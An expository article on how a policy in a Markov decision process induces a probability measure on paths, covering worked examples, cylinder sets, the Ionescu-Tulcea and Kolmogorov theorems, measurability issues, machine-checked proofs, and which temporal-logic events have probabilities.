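# How a Policy Determines the Probabilities of Outcomes in a Markov Decision Process

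## What happens when a policy runs in a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. At each step, a decision-maker chooses one of the actions available in the current state. That state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Researchers use MDPs to model robots, communication protocols, inventories, maintenance schedules and, more recently, software agents.

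*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) gives an early example, in which a machine sometimes makes a defective item and sometimes breaks down. The state records how many items the machine has made since each possible source of trouble was last inspected. The actions are to continue production, inspect, or replace a part. Bellman looked for the cheapest "inspection and replacement policy", and a rule for choosing actions is still commonly called a policy. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

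### States, actions and paths

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a finite set of actions. Each state s has at least one available action, and each available action a has a distribution P(· | s, a) over next states. Many definitions also include rewards or costs, but these are not needed to calculate the probabilities of outcomes.

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a system has to carry out a task. In the starting state s0, the only action is "go", which leads to s1 with probability 1. In s1, the system can attempt the task with either of two actions, "safe" or "risk". The action "safe" leads to success with probability 0.3, to failure with probability 0.1, and back to s0 for another attempt with probability 0.6. The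 action "risk" leads to success or failure with probability 0.5 each. Success and failure are final states, each with a single action, "stay", that leads back to the same state with probability 1. These loops are included only so that the theory can treat every run as infinite.

A path is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s0, a0, s1, a1, ..., in which each action is available in the state before it and each transition has a probability above zero. A finite path is an initial segment of a path that ends in a state, such as s0, go, s1, risk, failure. A run's history is the finite path it has covered so far. In the example, one path repeats go and safe forever, returning to s0 each time, so the task never ends.

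### Why the model alone gives no probability of success

The system succeeds on its first attempt with probability 0.3 if it plays safe and 0.5 if it takes the risk, and the model does not specify which action it takes. Averaging these to get 0.4 assumes that the system chooses each action with probability 0.5, which is not part of the model.

Larger models also need a policy before their outcomes have definite probabilities. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides most of what happens, but when it shows a basket, the player may take any fruit that is left. The full game has around 22,500 states. Although all the odds of the die are known, the probability of winning is undefined until we specify which fruit the player takes.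 Křetínský (2021) makes the general point in *Quantitative Verification* that quantities in an MDP are "not defined per se", but depend on the rule that resolves the choices.

The open choices need not belong to an agent. Forejt and colleagues note that they can also come from an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel components run, or parts of a system that the modeller left unspecified. This is why the literature also calls a policy a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary. "Adversary" suits work such as Segala's *Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems* (1995), where an algorithm has to meet a probability bound whichever open choices are made.

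### Kinds of policy

For each history h, a policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of choosing each action a available at the end of h. These probabilities add up to 1 for each history.

In the example, only s1 offers a choice. The agent can reach s1 again only by playing safe and returning to s0, since risk always ends the task. The number of visits to s1 therefore determines any history that ends there, and a policy can be written as a sequence p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where pₙ is the probability of playing safe on the nth visit. The usual kinds of policy can all be identified from this sequence.

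A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so all the pₙ are equal. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 at each history, so every pₙ is 0 or 1. Policies that are both memoryless and deterministic are functions from states to actions, and the example has only two of them, "always safe" and "always risk". One randomised memoryless policy, the 60/40 policy, plays safe with probability 0.6 and risk with probability 0.4 at every visit. "Safe once, then risk" is deterministic but depends on the history.

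A finite-memory policy tracks the past with a finite set of modes instead of remembering the full history. It has a starting mode, a rule that updates the mode after each step, and a rule that gives action probabilities from the mode and the current state. A memoryless policy is the case with one mode. Forejt and colleagues give an example with two modes: on the first visit to s1, the policy chooses safe with probability 0.6 and risk with probability 0.4, and on every later visit it chooses safe. We call this the first-try policy. A policy that chooses safe with probability n/(n+1) on the nth visit is not finite-memory, because it needs a different probability for each visit and a finite set of modes can provide only finitely many.

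Sources differ slightly on what makes a policy "Markov". Slides by the developers of the model checker PRISM use "Markovian" to mean memoryless. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) also allows a Markov policy to change with time. "Safe once, then risk" is Markov in this wider sense, because the nth visit to s1 always happens at the same step of the run, but it is not memoryless.

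The operator can also randomise just once, before the run. Suppose they toss a weighted coin and commit to "always safe" with probability 0.6 and to "always risk" otherwise. If they choose safe on the first visit, they must have committed to "always safe", so they will choose safe on every later visit. The sequence is therefore 0.6, 1, 1, 1, …, the same as for the first-try policy. This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem from game theory, by which a player who forgets nothing can produce the same probabilities with one draw at the start as with fresh draws at every step. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) discusses the theorem.

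In the other direction, imitating the 60/40 policy with one initial draw requires infinitely many deterministic policies. The operator must choose "play safe n times, then risk" with probability 0.6ⁿ × 0.4, which is positive for every n. Main and Randour prove that the equivalence fails under finite memory, because a single draw among finitely many deterministic policies is strictly weaker than randomising at each step.

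Agents built on large language models fit the same definition. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes such an agent as a chain of three parts. The first turns the history into a text prompt, the language model then produces a continuation with some probability, and a parser reads an action from that text. Together they give a probability for each action after each history, so they define a policy. If the parser finds no valid action, the surrounding software typically retries or falls back on a default, and this is also part of the policy. Such an agent need not keep the whole transcript. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent keeps a summary that takes finitely many values, such as the user's intent in a chat, and acts on the summary alone. The summary plays the same role as the modes above, except that its updates may be random.

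### The probability of a finite path

Once a policy is in place, every finite path has a probability, namely the probability that a run begins that way. After a history h the next action is a with probability π(a | h). After that action in state s the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Course notes on reinforcement learning theory from the University of Alberta apply the chain rule of probability to these two facts, splitting off the last step of the path, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. What comes out is a product with two factors per step:

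Pr(s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₙ) = π(a₀ | h₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · … · π(aₙ₋₁ | hₙ₋₁) · P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Here hₖ is the history up to the state sₖ. If the starting state is random, its probability is one more factor in the product.

Under the 60/40 policy, the path go, risk, failure has probability 0.2. The first step contributes a factor of 1 · 1, since go is the only action and s1 is the only next state. The second contributes 0.4 · 0.5, since the policy chooses risk with probability 0.4 and risk leads to failure with probability 0.5.

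The path go, safe, go, risk, success, with a return to s0 after safe, takes four steps:

(1 · 1) · (0.6 · 0.6) · (1 · 1) · (0.4 · 0.5) = 0.072

One factor of 0.6 is the policy's probability of playing safe, and the other is the model's probability of going back to s0. They are equal by coincidence. Under "safe once, then risk", the same path has probability 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. Under the first-try policy, it has probability 0 because that policy never takes the risk on a second visit.

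Two policies that agree on every history they can reach give every finite path the same probability, even if they differ on other histories. For example, the process never visits s1 twice under "always risk", so changing what that policy prescribes for a second visit would not change the probability of any path.

### The induced Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process with states and transition probabilities but no choices. An MDP and a policy together define a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. For an arbitrary policy, the chain's states have to be whole histories, since the next action may depend on any part of the past. From a history h that ends in s, the chain moves to the longer history "h, then a, then s′" with probability π(a | h) · P(s′ | s, a). These histories form an infinite tree. Under the 60/40 policy, the chain starts at s0 and moves to "s0, go, s1" with probability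 1. From there it has five branches: safe and back to s0 (0.36), safe and success (0.18), safe and failure (0.06), risk and success (0.2), and risk and failure (0.2).

Most of this tree is redundant for a memoryless policy, because two histories that end in the same state have the same probabilities for what happens next. Merging such histories shrinks the chain to the original four states. If we track only states, not actions, we can add the probabilities of the branches that lead to the same state. Under the 60/40 policy, the process then moves from s1 back to s0 with probability 0.36, to success with probability 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38, and to failure with probability 0.06 + 0.2 = 0.26.

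Two histories that end in the same state can leave a finite-memory policy in different modes, so each state of the smaller chain is a pair of a state and a mode. For the first-try policy, the chain contains s0 and s1 twice each, once for the first attempt and once for all later ones. Forejt and colleagues also store the last action in each state, so that the chain can still be used to answer questions about actions. The chain is finite with or without the stored action.

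| Policy | Situation in s1 | Back to s0 | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | any visit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Always risk | any visit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60/40 | any visit | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| First-try | first visit | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| First-try | later visits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method for building the induced chain of a language model. The method prompts the model for an action in each reachable state, follows only the transitions that action allows, and continues until it finds no new states. A model checker can then analyse the finished chain. This works because the prompt describes only the current state and because fixed random seeds make the model's answers deterministic. If the prompt included the whole transcript, the method would generally have to explore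 the tree of histories, which is infinite.

### Outcomes without a deadline

We can use the product formula to calculate the probability of any outcome within a fixed number of steps, because there are only finitely many paths to add up. Under the 60/40 policy, the probability of success within two steps is 0.38. Within four steps it is 0.38 + 0.36 · 0.38 = 0.5168, where the second term is the probability of returning to s0 once and succeeding on the next attempt.

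"The system succeeds sooner or later" has no such limit, because infinitely many finite paths lead to success and no fixed length covers them all. "The task never ends" is even harder to handle, because we can't tell from any finite path that it is true. However long the system has been trying, it may finish on the next attempt.

We also can't start from the probabilities of single infinite paths, because they can all be zero. In the example, the path of playing safe and returning for ever has a probability below 0.36ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero. This causes little trouble there, because the remaining paths end in success or failure and have positive probabilities. But if a policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at every step, for ever, then every infinite path has probability zero, as the Alberta notes point out. The run is still certain to follow one of these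 paths, so the total probability should be 1, but adding up their individual probabilities doesn't give 1.

The solution is to assign probabilities to sets of paths instead. A probability measure assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to sets of paths, with 1 for the set of all paths. If a set splits into non-overlapping pieces, even an infinite sequence of them, its probability is the sum of theirs. The product formula gives probabilities only for sets containing all the paths that share a given finite beginning. Feinstein and colleagues cite a theorem that each policy has exactly one measure that agrees with the step-by-step probabilities. Showing that this measure exists and is unique requires a separate argument.

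## How do one-step probabilities fix a probability on infinite paths?

The product formula gives the probability of every finite path. A single infinite path, such as the one that returns to s0 forever under "always safe", usually has probability 0, so we generally can't find the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of the infinite paths in it.

Hölzl's *Markov chains and Markov decision processes in Isabelle/HOL* gives the rule that an infinite sequence of states has probability 0 if infinitely many of its transitions have a probability below 1. This is right for a finite Markov chain, where the transition probabilities below 1 have a largest value, but it can fail when the policy changes with time. For example, a policy that can continue or stop a system at each step might continue at the nth step with probability 1 − 1/(n+1)². The probability that the system is still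 running after n steps is then (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which decreases towards 1/2 as n grows. The path that continues forever therefore has probability 1/2, even though each of its transitions has a probability below 1.

### Cylinders

The standard construction first assigns probabilities to sets of infinite paths called cylinders. The cylinder of a finite path w is the set of all infinite paths that begin with w, and its probability is the probability of w. Under "always safe", the cylinder of "s0, go, s1, safe, s0" has probability 0.6. The cylinder of the path consisting of only the starting state contains every infinite path and has probability 1.

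These values have to agree with one another. If w ends in the state s, one more step splits its cylinder into smaller cylinders, one for each action a and next state s′. Their probabilities add up to

Σₐ Σₛ′ Pr(w) · π(a | w) · P(s′ | s, a) = Pr(w) · Σₐ π(a | w) = Pr(w)

because the transition probabilities add up to 1 for each action, and the policy's probabilities add up to 1 for each history. Under the 60/40 policy, for example, the probabilities of the five branches that leave "s0, go, s1" add up to 1, which is the probability of that cylinder.

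We call a set of paths a finite-horizon set if, for some n, the first n steps determine whether a path belongs to it. In a finite MDP such a set is a union of finitely many disjoint cylinders, and its probability is the sum of theirs. For example, "success within four steps" has probability 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.48 under "always safe". Describing the same set by its first six steps takes more cylinders, but their probabilities have the same sum by the splitting rule. The probability of the union of two disjoint finite-horizon sets is the sum of their probabilities, since we can describe both sets at the longer of their two horizons.

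*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) uses "cylinder" for all finite-horizon sets. This convention suits continuous state spaces, where the probability of a single finite path is usually 0 and therefore uninformative.

### From finite horizons to all events

The event "the system eventually succeeds" is the union of the sets "success within n steps" over all n, though it is not itself a finite-horizon set. "The task never ends" is the complement of a similar union. The natural collection of events is therefore the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinders, the smallest family of sets of paths that contains every cylinder and is closed under complements and countable unions.

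Carathéodory's extension theorem extends the probabilities from the finite-horizon sets to this larger family, provided they are countably subadditive. This means that if a sequence of finite-horizon sets covers another finite-horizon set, the probabilities of the sets in the sequence must add up to at least the probability of the set they cover.

The extension uses an outer measure. For any set E of paths, we consider every sequence of cylinders that together cover E and add up the probabilities in each sequence. The outer measure of E is the greatest lower bound of these totals. Under "always safe", the never-ending path lies in the cylinder of n returns, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. Since n can be as large as we like, the outer measure of that path is 0. For "eventually succeeds", the cover with the smallest total uses one cylinder for each possible number of returns before success, and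 the total is 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.108 + … = 0.75.

Every set of paths has an outer measure, but the outer measures of very irregular disjoint sets may not add up to that of their union. We therefore keep only the sets E for which, given any set F, the outer measures of the part of F inside E and the part outside E add up to that of F. By Carathéodory's theorem, these sets form a sigma-algebra that includes the cylinders, and on it the outer measure is a probability measure. Without subadditivity, some sequence of cylinders might cover another cylinder even though their probabilities sum to less than its own, and the extension would then contradict the product formula.

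### The hard step

So far every sum over finite-horizon sets has had finitely many terms, but subadditivity concerns infinite sequences of sets. Marion explains that it is enough to prove continuity at the empty set. Let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … be finite-horizon sets with no path common to all of them. Continuity at the empty set means that their probabilities tend to 0.

To see the connection, suppose that a finite-horizon set B splits into infinitely many disjoint finite-horizon pieces B₁, B₂, …, and let Aₙ be what remains of B after removing the first n pieces. Every path in B lies in some piece, so no path survives in all the Aₙ. Finite additivity gives

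Pr(B) = Pr(B₁) + … + Pr(Bₙ) + Pr(Aₙ)

so the infinite sum equals Pr(B) exactly when Pr(Aₙ) tends to 0. (Overlapping covers reduce to this case once we remove the overlaps.)

Continuity can fail if the space lacks some paths. Suppose "safe" always led back to s0, and we had left the never-ending path out of the space because no real system runs for ever. Under "always safe", the set of paths with at least n returns would have probability 1 for every n. But every remaining path eventually stops returning, so no path would lie in all of these sets. The one-step probabilities would be consistent, but no probability measure on this space would match them.

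This problem does not arise in a finite MDP when all the infinite paths are included. Each finite path has only finitely many one-step extensions, so a decreasing sequence of non-empty finite-horizon sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … always has a path in common. There are finitely many possible first steps from the starting state, so at least one of them must occur in Aₙ for infinitely many n. Since the sets are decreasing, that first step occurs in every Aₙ. Repeating the argument among paths with that first step gives a second step, then a third, and so on. The resulting infinite path lies in each Aₙ, because membership in Aₙ depends on only finitely many initial steps and some path in Aₙ shares those steps.

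This is Kőnig's lemma or, in topological terms, the compactness of the path space. If no path is in all the Aₙ, then some Aₙ is empty, and from that n on the probabilities are exactly 0. The argument doesn't use the probabilities, so on a finite MDP any consistent assignment of values to cylinders extends to a measure.

### Infinitely many successors

Compactness fails if any step has infinitely many possible results. Suppose the first step draws a number k = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Then the sets "k is greater than n" are all non-empty but have no path in common. Their probabilities are 2⁻ⁿ, which tend to 0, but we can't use Kőnig's lemma to prove it. In 1949 Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved a theorem that covers this case and holds for any state space.

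Suppose, for contradiction, that continuity fails. Let the Aₙ be decreasing finite-horizon sets, each with probability at least ε for some fixed ε > 0. We will build a path that lies in all of them by choosing one state at a time.

Let x₀ be the starting state and κ₀(x₀, ·) the distribution of the next state. For each possible next state x₁, let fₙ(x₁) be the probability of Aₙ once the run has moved to x₁. The probability of Aₙ is the average of these values:

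Pr(Aₙ) = ∫ fₙ(x₁) κ₀(x₀, dx₁) ≥ ε

With countably many states, the integral is a weighted sum. fₙ(x₁) never increases as n grows, so it has a limit g(x₁). By the dominated convergence theorem, we can exchange the limit and the average, so the average of g is also at least ε. If g were below ε everywhere, its average would be below ε. Some state x₁ must therefore have g(x₁) ≥ ε, and for this x₁ the probability of Aₙ is still at least ε for every n.

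Taking the limit lets us choose one next state that keeps the probability of Aₙ at ε or more for every n. Such a state exists for each n separately, but without the limit the state could change with n.

Repeating the argument from x₁ gives x₂, repeating it from x₂ gives x₃, and so on. After any number of these choices, every Aₙ still has probability at least ε. Whether a path belongs to a given Aₙ depends only on its first m steps, for some m, so once we have chosen m states, the probability of Aₙ is either 0 or 1. It is at least ε, so it is 1. The chosen path therefore lies in every Aₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the sets have no path in common.

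In the continue-or-stop system, let Aₙ be the set of paths still running after n steps. Every Aₙ has probability above 1/2. Given a stop, the later sets have probability 0, so the path constructed in the argument must continue at every step. This path has positive probability, but in general the argument proves only that such a path exists.

The proof in *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL* (Hölzl, 2017) keeps the limiting probability above 0 at each step rather than above a fixed ε. This is enough because the last step only needs the probability to be positive. Hölzl also identifies the principle behind "and so on" as the axiom of dependent choice, which allows an infinite sequence of choices that each depend on the earlier ones.

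### Why there is only one such measure

Suppose two probability measures P and Q agree on every cylinder. The family of all events on which they agree contains the set of all paths. If it contains E, it also contains the complement of E, whose probability under each measure is 1 minus the probability of E. It is also closed under countable unions of disjoint sets, because under each measure the probability of such a union is the sum of the probabilities of its sets.

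These three properties are slightly weaker than those of a sigma-algebra, which must also contain unions of overlapping sets. By the π-λ theorem, if a family with these properties includes a collection closed under intersection, it includes the whole sigma-algebra generated by that collection. Two cylinders are either disjoint or one contains the other, so the cylinders together with the empty set are closed under intersection. P and Q therefore agree on every event.

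The condition on intersections is important because the probabilities of separate events do not determine the probability that they occur together. Two fair coins both show heads with probability 1/4 if they are independent, but with probability 1/2 if they always land the same way. Likewise, the distribution of the state and action at each separate time does not determine the path measure. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, explains that Shreve and Bertsekas used these separate distributions to study discounted and total costs. This method fails for many risk measures because they depend on how costs combine along a path, so Yu works with the path measures themselves.

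Uniqueness lets us answer questions about infinite behaviour by looking at finite paths. The first-try policy and the operator's weighted coin toss before the run give every finite path the same probability, so they must also give every event the same probability, including events that we can't decide from any finite path.

The same reasoning applies to two models under one policy. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes a small maze in which an agent can wait or run. Waiting shows "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each. In one model the maze has a memory, and running shows the first observation again. In the other, running also shows "left" or "right" with probability 1/2 each, whatever came first. If the agent always waits, the two models produce the same path measure, so no amount of data from that policy can shift the odds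 between them, even though the policy reaches each of the two memory states with probability 1/2. Running once would shift the odds, because after "wait, left" the probability of seeing "right" on running is 0 in the model with memory and 1/2 in the other.

### Kernels that depend on the whole history

The Ionescu-Tulcea argument also works when the next state depends on the whole history. Marion's statement of the theorem uses a sequence of spaces X₀, X₁, X₂, … and, for each n, a kernel κₙ that maps the history x₀, …, xₙ to a probability distribution on Xₙ₊₁. Each kernel must be measurable, which roughly means that its probabilities vary regularly enough with the history for us to integrate them. Then, for each starting point, there is exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences under which, for every n, the first n steps have the distribution obtained by applying κ₀, …, κₙ₋₁ in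 turn.

For an MDP, each point after the start can be a pair of an action and the state it leads to. If h is a history that ends in s, the kernel is

κₙ(h; a, s′) = π(a | h) · P(s′ | s, a)

Because κₙ may depend on all of h, the theorem covers every history-dependent policy on a finite MDP, including the policy that plays safe with probability n/(n+1) on the nth visit, which requires infinite memory. The environment may also depend on the past, as in Murjani and Patel's maze.

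For memoryless policies on general state spaces, *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) gives the cylinder probabilities as nested integrals. Let the run start in x₀ with the action a₀, and let P^π be the transition probabilities after averaging over the policy's choice of action. The probability that the next n states lie in the sets B₁, …, Bₙ is

∫_B₁ P(dx₁ | x₀, a₀) ∫_B₂ P^π(dx₂ | x₁) … ∫_Bₙ P^π(dxₙ | xₙ₋₁)

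With finitely many states, this is the sum of the product formula over all finite paths that pass through those sets.

Marion also constructs, for every time m, a kernel that takes the history up to m and returns a distribution over whole paths, and proves that it gives the conditional probabilities of events given that history. Under the first-try policy, for example, a run that has returned to s0 once behaves from then on like "always safe", and its probability of eventual success is 0.75. Unlike the elementary definition of conditional probability, the kernels don't require dividing by the probability of the history, which is 0 for nearly all histories in a continuous space.

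### Kolmogorov's extension theorem

Many textbooks instead construct infinite processes with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which starts from a joint distribution for each finite set of times rather than from one-step kernels. These distributions must be consistent, meaning that dropping some of the times from one of them gives the distribution for the times that remain. The times need not form a sequence, and there can be uncountably many of them. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to construct Brownian motion, a random path in continuous time. Picking one state after another would not work there, because continuous time has no next moment.

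Consistent distributions may have no common extension unless the spaces satisfy some condition. The usual one is that they are Polish, which covers countable sets, the real line and most other spaces that occur in applications. As Degenne and colleagues point out, the proof uses a consequence of this condition, that compact subsets can approximate the probability of any measurable set from inside. Compactness then serves the same purpose as Kőnig's lemma in the finite case.

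An MDP runs in discrete steps and its kernels are given, so Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem applies directly. For finite or countable models, either theorem works. The choice mattered to Hölzl, who wanted to build Markov processes from other Markov processes without checking at each stage that the new state space was still Polish.

### Continuous states and actions

In a finite or countable MDP, any rule that gives action probabilities after each history is a valid policy. This is not true for a robot whose state is a position and whose action is a steering angle. Suppose that its starting position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that a policy steers left exactly when the position lies in some set V. The probability of steering left at the first step is then the length of V. But the axiom of choice implies that some sets have no length, and if V is one of them, even this first probability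 is undefined. The definition of a policy must therefore require that, for each measurable set of actions, the probability of choosing an action from that set is a measurable function of the history.

The usual requirement is Borel measurability. The Borel sets are the sets in the sigma-algebra generated by the open sets, and every continuous function is Borel measurable. A policy that computes a steering angle with a continuous neural network and then adds Gaussian noise meets this requirement.

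Difficulties arise when the available actions depend on the state. Let A(x) be the non-empty set of actions available in x, and let Γ be the set of all pairs (x, a) with a in A(x). A policy has to choose from A(x) in every state x. Yu notes that there may be no Borel measurable policy that does so, even if Γ is a Borel set. Randomising does not help, because if a randomised Borel policy could meet this requirement for a given Γ, a deterministic one could too.

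One remedy is to assume more about the model. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) discusses models in which Γ is open, the transition probabilities vary continuously, and the costs are bounded above and upper semicontinuous, meaning that they never jump downwards in the limit. Under discounted costs, these models have deterministic Borel policies that come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

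Yu's framework instead admits more policies. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution on the space, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of probability 0. Every distribution therefore gives it a definite probability. If Γ is analytic, meaning that it is the image of a Borel set under a Borel measurable function, the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem gives a universally measurable way to choose an available action in each state. All Borel sets are analytic, so these models always have at least one deterministic, memoryless policy.

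A universally measurable policy and a starting distribution still determine exactly one path measure, which Yu calls a strategic measure. Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem does not apply directly, because a universally measurable function of a whole history may not be measurable in the product sigma-algebra that the theorem uses. But once the starting distribution is fixed, we can replace the policy at each step with a Borel rule that differs from it only on a set of histories with total probability 0, and apply the theorem to the replacement. The Borel rule may choose unavailable actions on those histories, which is why it doesn't count as a policy.

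These distinctions seldom matter to someone who wants to know what a given policy will do, but they matter in theorems about all policies or the best policy. According to Yu, the classical results provide Borel policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for almost all starting states, whereas universally measurable policies can achieve this for every starting state. When the controller faces an opponent, the standard axioms of set theory leave some of the measurability questions open, so Yu adds another axiom, analytic determinacy, to settle them.

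### Machine-checked proofs

Two proof assistants, Isabelle and Lean, have checked proofs of Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every inference in a proof written in its formal language.

Hölzl's earlier work in Isabelle, on Markov chains and MDPs with discrete states, avoided the hard step by using a table of random next states, with a row for each time and a column for each state. Each entry is drawn from the distribution for its column's state, independently of all the other entries. A run in state s at time n moves to the state in row n, column s. Isabelle's library already contained infinite products of independent draws, so the probability of a set of paths could be defined as the probability of the tables that produce a path in that set. For an MDP, Hölzl first fixes a scheduler, which may depend on the history, and then applies the construction to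 the Markov chain the scheduler induces.

The 2017 formalisation proves Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem itself, for kernels that depend on all earlier states, in about 340 lines. Hölzl uses the theorem to build Markov processes on arbitrary measurable state spaces and shows that each is the only process with its transition kernel. Hölzl then constructs continuous-time Markov chains, which stay in each state for a random length of time. The theorem also shortened the proof that infinite product measures exist from about 300 lines to 90.

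Marion's proof is part of Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean. The proof produces the kernels from histories to whole paths described above, and it allows a different type of object at each time, whereas the Isabelle version uses a single type. Much of the work went into details that a written proof would omit. Lean treats (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) as different types, so even composing three kernels required explicit conversions between the two. Marion also found that it is impossible to prove at this level of generality that a path continued from a given history almost surely begins with that history. This seems obvious, but in an arbitrary measurable space the set of paths that begin differently may not be measurable.

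According to *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025), the theorem's main use in Mathlib so far is to define products of arbitrarily many probability measures. Policies do not appear in either the Isabelle theorem or the Lean one, so to obtain the path measure of an MDP, a user has to combine the policy and the transition probabilities into a single kernel on histories. For universally measurable policies, the user would also have to formalise the replacement by Borel rules.

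## Which outcomes have a probability?

A path measure gives a probability to every set of paths in the sigma-algebra generated by the cylinders. To check that a requirement such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger" has a probability, we build the set of paths that meet the requirement out of cylinders, using only complements, countable unions and countable intersections.

### From English to sets of paths

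Let B be a set of states, and let Bₘ be the finite-horizon set of paths that are in B after m steps. The event "reach B" is the countable union of all the Bₘ, just as "the system eventually succeeds" is a countable union. The event "never reach B" is the complement of "reach B".

*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2011) expresses the event "reach B" as the union of the cylinders of all finite paths that enter B only at their last state. These cylinders don't overlap, so the probability of reaching B is the sum of their probabilities. The earlier sum for success under "always safe" is an example.

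A path visits B infinitely often if, for every time n, it is in B at n or later. For a fixed n, the paths that are in B at n or later form the union of Bₙ, Bₙ₊₁ and so on. Intersecting these unions over all n gives the set of paths that visit B infinitely often. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2011) uses this argument for questions such as whether a protocol successfully sends a message infinitely often. "Eventually stay in B for ever" is the complement of visiting the states outside B infinitely often. In the running example, only the endless-retry path visits s1 infinitely often.

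| Requirement | Set of paths | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reach B | B₀ ∪ B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … | F B |
| Never reach B | complement of the set above | G ¬B |
| Reach B before A | ⋃ₘ (Bₘ without A₀, …, Aₘ₋₁) | ¬A U B |
| Visit B infinitely often | ⋂ₙ (Bₙ ∪ Bₙ₊₁ ∪ …) | G F B |
| Eventually stay in B for ever | ⋃ₙ (Bₙ ∩ Bₙ₊₁ ∩ …) | F G B |

An English description often fits more than one set of paths. "The device warns before it shuts down" could mean only that the device never shuts down without an earlier warning, or it could also require that a warning occurs. A path on which the device runs forever with neither a warning nor a shutdown fits the first reading but not the second. Both sets are events, but they can have different probabilities.

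### Linear temporal logic

The formulas in the last column are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for events over time. Its basic propositions, such as "the state is success" or "the action is risk", are true or false at each step. We combine them with "and", "not" and two temporal operators. X ψ means that ψ holds at the next step. ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until") means that ψ₂ holds at some point and ψ₁ holds at every step before it. The other two operators are abbreviations. F ψ ("eventually") stands for true U ψ, and G ψ ("always") stands for ¬F ¬ψ.

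Nesting these operators can express events that are not in the table. Forejt and colleagues use the formula G (go → X risk), which means every "go" is immediately followed by "risk". In the running example, it holds on every path that "always risk" can produce and fails on every path that includes "safe". The formula F (go ∧ X F go) means the system makes at least two attempts.

Every LTL formula describes an event, and we can prove this one operator at a time. For a formula ψ and a time i, let Eᵢ(ψ) be the set of paths that satisfy ψ if we start reading them at time i. If ψ is a basic proposition, the first i + 1 steps determine whether a path is in Eᵢ(ψ), so this is a finite-horizon set. "And" and "not" correspond to intersection and complement. For the temporal operators,

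Eᵢ(X ψ) = Eᵢ₊₁(ψ)

Eᵢ(ψ₁ U ψ₂) = ⋃ₖ≥ᵢ [ Eₖ(ψ₂) ∩ Eᵢ(ψ₁) ∩ … ∩ Eₖ₋₁(ψ₁) ]

The union is countable and each intersection is finite, so if the sets for ψ₁ and ψ₂ are events, the sets for the longer formula are events too.

### Omega-regular events

LTL can't express some simple patterns, such as "the alarm sounds at every second step, whatever happens in between". A small automaton can check this pattern by tracking whether the current step is odd or even. The events that finite automata can recognise on infinite paths are called omega-regular, and they include all LTL events. Bustan, Rubin and Vardi, in *Verifying ω-Regular Properties of Markov Chains*, note that most newer industrial specification languages have this greater expressive power.

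Deterministic Rabin automata can recognise them all. Such an automaton reads the path one step at a time, and each step determines its next state. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (L, K), where L and K are sets of automaton states. It accepts a path if, for at least one pair, it visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often.

The automaton's state after m steps depends only on the first m steps of the path, so the paths on which the automaton is in K after m steps form a finite-horizon set. The paths on which it visits K infinitely often then form an event, by the same argument as for B above. The set of accepted paths is a finite combination of such events, so it is also an event.

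The argument does not work directly for a nondeterministic automaton, which can have many runs on the same path and accepts the path if at least one run is accepting. There may be uncountably many runs, so we can't simply take a union over them. But for every nondeterministic automaton of the usual kind, some deterministic Rabin automaton accepts the same paths.

The original result comes from Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). Courcoubetis and Yannakakis explain in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* that it covers every LTL formula and every omega-automaton, both for Markov chains and for models in which a scheduler, or policy, makes choices. The sigma-algebra is the same for every policy, so changing the policy can change an event's probability but not whether it has one.

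### Bounds on probabilities

An LTL formula is true or false of a path, so it cannot express "the system succeeds with probability at least 0.7". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) expresses this with a formula that is true or false in a state. A state satisfies P≥0.7[F success] if, under every policy, a run from that state eventually succeeds with probability at least 0.7. The bound can also use ≤, < or >.

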